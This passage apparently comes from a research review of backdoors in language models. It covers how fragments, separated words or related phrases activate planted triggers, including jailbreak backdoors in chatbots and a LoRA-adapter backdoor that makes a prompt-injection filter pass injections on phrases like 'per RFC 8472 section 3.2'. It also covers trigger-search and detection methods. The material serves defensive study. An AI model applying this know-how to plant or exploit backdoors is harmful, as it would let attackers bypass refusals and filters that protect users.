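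The table gives the results for models trained on this one trigger. "Tom Jerry" never appeared in the poisoned examples, so its rate is the baseline.

| Inserted text | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| James and Bond, one word between | 74.3% | 78.2% | 90.6% |
| James and Bond, two words between | 50.0% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| James and Bond, three words between | 45.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
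| James and Bond, 20 words between | 43.7% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
| James | 42.7% | 43.2% | 49.9% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Tom Jerry | 19.9% | 18.8% | 20.1% |

A single name works about half as often as the full phrase, but that ratio overstates the name's effect because the floor is high. After correction for the floor, "James" moved 29% of the remaining texts into the target class on Llama, 30% on Qwen and 37% on Gemma. The full phrase moved 84%, 83% and 98%, so one of its two words kept a little over a third of its effect.

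In the rows with extra words, the two names together do hardly better than "James" alone when they are 20 words apart. Most of the pair's extra effect disappears once two or three words separate the names. The models had evidently learned to respond to the pair as a unit, in addition to a weaker link for each name.

Word order matters too. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that reversing "James Bond" to "Bond James" significantly lowered the success rate. Replacing one name with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also lowered success but left it well above the floor. "Bind" resembles "Bond" much more in spelling than in meaning, so these examples don't show which kind of similarity the models relied on.

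The differences are too large to be noise between runs. In a separate set of runs, the full phrase succeeded 89.5%, 89.1% and 98.6% of the time on the three models, within three percentage points of the rates in the table. The results may not generalise to a trigger made of two unrelated words, because "James Bond" is a famous name and the two words had surely appeared together many times in the models' training data before the poisoning.

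#### Adding similar phrases to the training data

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers. They ranked candidate words by how close their embeddings were to those of "James" and "Bond", and took the other triggers from near the top of the ranking or from further down. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Triggers in training | "James" alone | James and Bond, 20 words between |
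|---|---:|---:|
| "James Bond" only | 42.7% | 43.7% |
| With phrases ranked 51–100 | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| With phrases ranked 11–50 | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| With phrases ranked 1–10 | 70.9% | 86.4% |

Adding distant phrases made almost no difference, so the gains from close phrases cannot come only from the larger number of poisoned examples. The model apparently learned a looser rule from phrases such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and many similar names satisfy it. The other two models showed the same trend.

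Image backdoors also became more tolerant when their training triggers varied, but their training data contained the same kind of change as the test, such as faded squares or shifted patches. Here no training example separated the two names, yet training on several similar phrases still made the backdoor tolerate that change, perhaps because each name had become a stronger trigger on its own.

### How a model combines the words

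An experiment with a harmless backdoor gives some idea of why a phrase can work better than its separate words. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers built in two triggers. Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

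Earlier work on the French trigger, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, traced its effect through the network in three steps.

1. In the early layers, attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another, combine the three words at the position of the last one.
2. The middle layers pass the combined signal along.
3. The final layer turns it into a preference for French words.

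If the James Bond models work in a similar way, a missing or displaced word would leave the early layers with less to combine. Attention heads can connect distant words, so in principle they could handle a gap of two words, but they would have to learn to do so, and training on an intact phrase doesn't reward it. Nobody has tested this explanation on partial versions of the Gaperon triggers.

Antoun and colleagues also found a way to activate a backdoor without any trigger words. They identified directions in the model's internal activations that stood out when the trigger was present, and then added one of these directions to the activations for ordinary English text:

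x' = x + α·m·d

Here x is the original activation, d is the direction, m is the feature's estimated maximum on ordinary text, and α sets the strength. In tests on the larger model, which has eight billion parameters, the best direction made the model continue 95% of ordinary prompts in French. The best result for German in the same tests was 7%.

This α can vary continuously, so it is the closest equivalent to an opacity control in a working text backdoor. Antoun and colleagues report the best rate for each group of tests rather than the rate at each strength, so their results do not show whether the switch to French happens over a narrow range of α. The results do show that detecting the trigger is partly separate from acting on it, since some features responded almost exclusively to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language.

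### Fragments and positions in chatbots

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a July 2026 study of chatbots, Li, Han and colleagues concluded that a trigger's exact form and position in the prompt make little difference. This looks like the opposite of the James Bond results.

Researchers planted backdoors that made two chatbots answer harmful requests instead of refusing. The three triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". For each backdoor, they used 50 harmful requests for training and 50 others for testing. Another language model judged whether each reply really answered the request.

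| Trigger | Model | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadMagic | Llama-2 7B | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Discussing OpenAI | Llama-2 7B | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Current year: 2024 | Llama-2 7B | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| BadMagic | Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Discussing OpenAI | Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Current year: 2024 | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Position matters much less here than it did for a patch on a convolutional network, where a shift of a few pixels could decide whether the attack succeeded, but "little difference" understates its effect. With 50 requests, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so many of the gaps in the table could be chance, though a fall from 66% to 18% is too large to be. "Discussing OpenAI" did worst at the end of the prompt on both models, which makes a real effect more likely.

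Li, Han and colleagues also cut each trigger at various points, often mid-word, to make ten shorter versions. Some worked as well as the original. On Llama-2, "cussing OpenAI" succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the whole phrase. But the averages follow a clear trend. In this table, the long fragments are left by the smallest cut at either end of each trigger, and the short fragments by the largest.

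| Text in the prompt | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole trigger | 67% | 49% |
| Long fragments | 57% | 37% |
| Short fragments | 38% | 22% |

Individual results are less orderly. On Llama-2, "BadMag" succeeded 66% of the time, but the longer "BadMagi" only 40%. One possible reason is that removing a letter can change how the model divides a word into tokens, so a longer fragment may share fewer tokens with the full trigger. The shrunken bomb picture was also inconsistent, working worse at some larger widths than at smaller ones.

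#### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies agree that the trigger works less often as less of the phrase remains, but they disagree about how well short fragments work. The chatbot results are hard to interpret on this point because Li, Han and colleagues do not compare the success rates for fragments with the share of harmful requests that the same models answered with no trigger.

That share could be substantial. All 50 harmful requests used to plant a backdoor carried the trigger. A model trained this way might learn to answer harmful requests when the trigger is present, or it might become more likely to answer them with or without it. On Llama-2, the least successful fragment scored 30%. If the floor were also about 30%, "Current" at 32% would have had almost no effect.

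The Qwen2.5 model with the "BadMagic" backdoor answered only 6% of requests when the prompt contained "gic", so it probably still refused most requests without the trigger. With "BadM" in the prompt, it answered 48%, almost as many as with the whole trigger. In this case, part of the phrase does seem to have activated the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues give evidence for the more general explanation in a post on the forum LessWrong. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on both backdoored and clean models. In most backdoored models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

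Most of these models still refused harmful requests when the prompt contained no trigger. A low success rate without a trigger is therefore not enough to show that a backdoor is specific to its trigger, because a model can refuse plain requests but comply when almost any odd word follows them. Hughes and colleagues also found that their backdoored models were significantly more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

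The James Bond models were much less susceptible to this kind of general weakening. About 97% of their training examples had no trigger and a correct label, and success with an untrained name was around 20%. The tasks in the two studies also differed, since a classifier chooses between a few labels while a chatbot has to abandon a refusal and write a useful answer. A direct comparison would require testing both tasks with the same fragments, an unrelated phrase and a clean model.

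### When a trigger spreads to related phrases

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) ran a better-controlled test of backdoors in LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a large language model behaves without changing its original weights. People often share adapters online, so a user may install one without knowing how its maker trained it.

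Lelle trained adapters that turned a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a system's instructions. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a numbered document describing an internet standard, made the filter label an injection as harmless. Lelle added between 0 and 50 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones and tested 42 phrases on the resulting adapters.

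| Text before the prompt | 0 poisoned | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted trigger | 0% | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Planted trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 0% | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section | 0% | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC references without a section | 0% | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards with a section | 0% | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
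| Section number only | 0% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Unrelated rare phrases | 0% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisoned examples, almost any mention of an RFC activated the backdoor, with or without a section number. References to another standard in the same format mostly failed. The adapter had tied the backdoor to "RFC" followed by a number, whereas Lelle had expected it to learn the general form of a technical citation. The clean adapter scored 0% for every phrase, so none of them caused the filter to err without poisoning.

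Lelle suggests that an adapter first memorises something close to the exact phrase and later, with more poisoned examples, reorganises around "RFC". The thresholds that explained the fading curves may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the strength needed to change the label follows a normal distribution across prompts, and other RFC references are always 0.7 standard deviations weaker than the planted trigger. The other references should then succeed on about 27% of prompts when the planted trigger succeeds on 53%, and on about 95% when it succeeds on 99%.

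Both figures are close to the measured ones, although only the rule's overall strength has changed. The fit is worse at 15 poisoned examples, where the same calculation gives 8% but the measured rate was 16%. These rates come from one adapter at each poisoning level and only 60 test injections, which is too little data to tell which account is right.

#### A second phrase and a second model

A different trigger did not generalize the same way. With the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", 25 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 79%, compared with 100% for the RFC phrase. The backdoor still worked when the verb or the ending changed, but it depended on capital letters, and no other category of phrase in the test set activated it. The RFC phrase contains one rare and distinctive token, while the longer phrase consists mostly of common words. Lelle concludes that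 the adapter had to rely on several words together.

Changing the model also changed which phrases worked. When Lelle trained adapters for a small Llama model on the RFC phrase, they learned to respond to its first word. Phrases beginning with a lowercase "per" succeeded 90% of the time, even when the rest was an unrelated rare phrase, compared with 5% for other phrases. Two models can learn different triggers from the same poisoned examples. Here, a rule based on "per" fit the training data as well as one based on "RFC", since every poisoned prompt contained both.

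This affects anyone who tests an adapter by trying suspicious phrases. Lelle tested 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones this way. When adapters were scored by the phrases' average success, a set of phrases that included other RFC references identified all 30 poisoned adapters, even without the planted phrase. A set with no RFC references identified 26. The four it missed each had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for the planted trigger itself to work reliably.

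The table compares how far these four studies support general conclusions about altered phrases.

| Study | Planted phrases | Unpoisoned comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sivapiromrat and colleagues | One for the tests of missing, separated and reordered words | Models retrained on clean data, tested with whole phrases |
| Li, Han and colleagues | Three | None for fragments or positions |
| Hughes and colleagues | A single-token trigger and one based on related phrases | A clean model, tested with the same list of tokens |
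| Lelle | Two, with the detailed results for one | Clean adapters, tested with the altered phrases |

Only the comparisons by Hughes and colleagues and by Lelle can show whether an unplanted phrase would have worked without the backdoor. The retrained models of Sivapiromrat and colleagues show only that the whole trigger phrases had little effect after clean training, with average success rates of 21% to 24%.

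### Training a model to ignore near-matches

Some language-model backdoors require a much closer match to the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. In further experiments, they measured what they call near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts on which a similar-looking but different trigger fails to activate the backdoor.

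They did this for two backdoors, one that made Pythia 6.9B switch from English to German and one that made Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests. Near-trigger accuracy was high for both, even when the planted trigger itself worked almost every time.

The training data for the Llama backdoor may partly explain why it behaved differently from the chatbots that responded to fragments. For every harmful request that contained the trigger and was answered, Souly and colleagues included one that lacked the trigger and was refused. The model therefore could not fit the data by becoming more willing to answer in general. This does not explain why near-matches also failed, since training on refusals without a trigger does not directly teach the model how to treat an almost correct trigger. How similar the near-matches were also matters, and "similar-looking" could mean anything from one changed letter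 to a different phrase of the same length.

Other attacks train the model directly on incomplete or incorrect triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor meant to respond only to four short strings in an exact order. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor whose trigger has two parts, one in the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, and one in the user's message. Its training includes counterexamples so that neither part should work alone, and a phrase in the wrong place counts as an incomplete trigger.

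In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a prompt expressed an obsession with the series. About 5% of the training examples met this condition, and roughly as many nearly met it but had normal replies. The backdoor activated on all the test prompts that met the condition and on no others.

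The trigger here is a meaning that many sentences can express, yet the backdoor was stricter than the image networks that responded to some incomplete sets of bars. How strict a backdoor is thus depends more on the counterexamples in training than on whether the trigger has a fixed form. The strictness also took time to develop, and early in training the backdoor still activated on a significant share of prompts that did not meet the condition. Lelle's adapters, which had no near-matches among their correctly labelled examples, responded to more phrases as the number of poisoned examples grew.

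### Searching for an unknown phrase

As with image networks, a search for a text trigger may find one that works but does not resemble the planted one. Li, Han and colleagues started from three neutral tokens and repeatedly replaced one with another that made the model treat harmful requests more like harmless ones. They applied this method to five chatbots, each with four different backdoors.

The recovered triggers were mostly meaningless strings of symbols and word fragments, with no visible relation to the planted phrases. For every chatbot, their average success rate on 712 harmful requests was within three percentage points of the planted triggers' average. This is partly because the researchers kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate on a smaller set of requests.

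These strings could be alternative triggers for the backdoor, or jailbreaks that would also work on clean models. The study includes one piece of evidence linking them to the backdoor. Suppressing about 0.1% of the neurons cut average attack success from 65% to about 3% with both recovered and planted triggers. But any harmful request that gets past a model's refusals may depend on some of the same neurons. Running the recovered strings on unpoisoned copies of the chatbots would be a more direct test.

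Hughes and colleagues used a similar search on their own backdoored models, but it produced generic jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. They then measured how sharply each token disrupts the weights that carry out refusals, on the theory that a planted trigger disrupts these more than a jailbreak does. When they combined this with a measure of the refusal itself, they identified the planted trigger 42% of the time.

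They also point out that ordinary instructions can look like triggers. "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt reliably changes a model's output, although nobody planted it. They conclude that anyone searching for triggers has to know which behaviour to look for, since a language model responds to many phrases in harmless, intended ways.

#### Memorised examples

Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Haselhorst et al., 2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The scanner gets a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, then looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's outputs and attention heads. If the model has memorised such examples, this can recover a working trigger, in contrast to a search that accepts any effective string.

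The approach has less evidence to use when a model has learned a general condition instead of a fixed phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorised examples. Recovering part of a trigger could still be useful for some backdoors. In the James Bond models, either name alone raised attack success to about twice the floor, which was enough to show that something was wrong.

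#### A prompt near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method for finding prompts that come close to the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the public model should learn to imitate everything except the backdoor. The method then flags the prompts on which the two models differ most as suspicious.

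For the Voldemort backdoor, they scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, written by another language model that was given no information about any backdoor. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. In one version of the test, the Harry Potter group ranked first of the 518. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, so the search had found prompts that resembled the trigger but would not activate the backdoor.

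Prompts that met the condition scored about 204. The near-matches therefore had a small effect inside the model and none on its reply. This resembles a target margin that has shifted without crossing zero. But the effect could also come from the training data, which included near-matches with normal replies. Learning to tell these apart from the real trigger could have changed how the model processes them.

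As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for every model they examined, including other backdoored models whose triggers were unrelated to Harry Potter. Their method ranked relevant prompts better than chance for all eight backdoors. They expect the method to help little when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics to lead an investigator to it.
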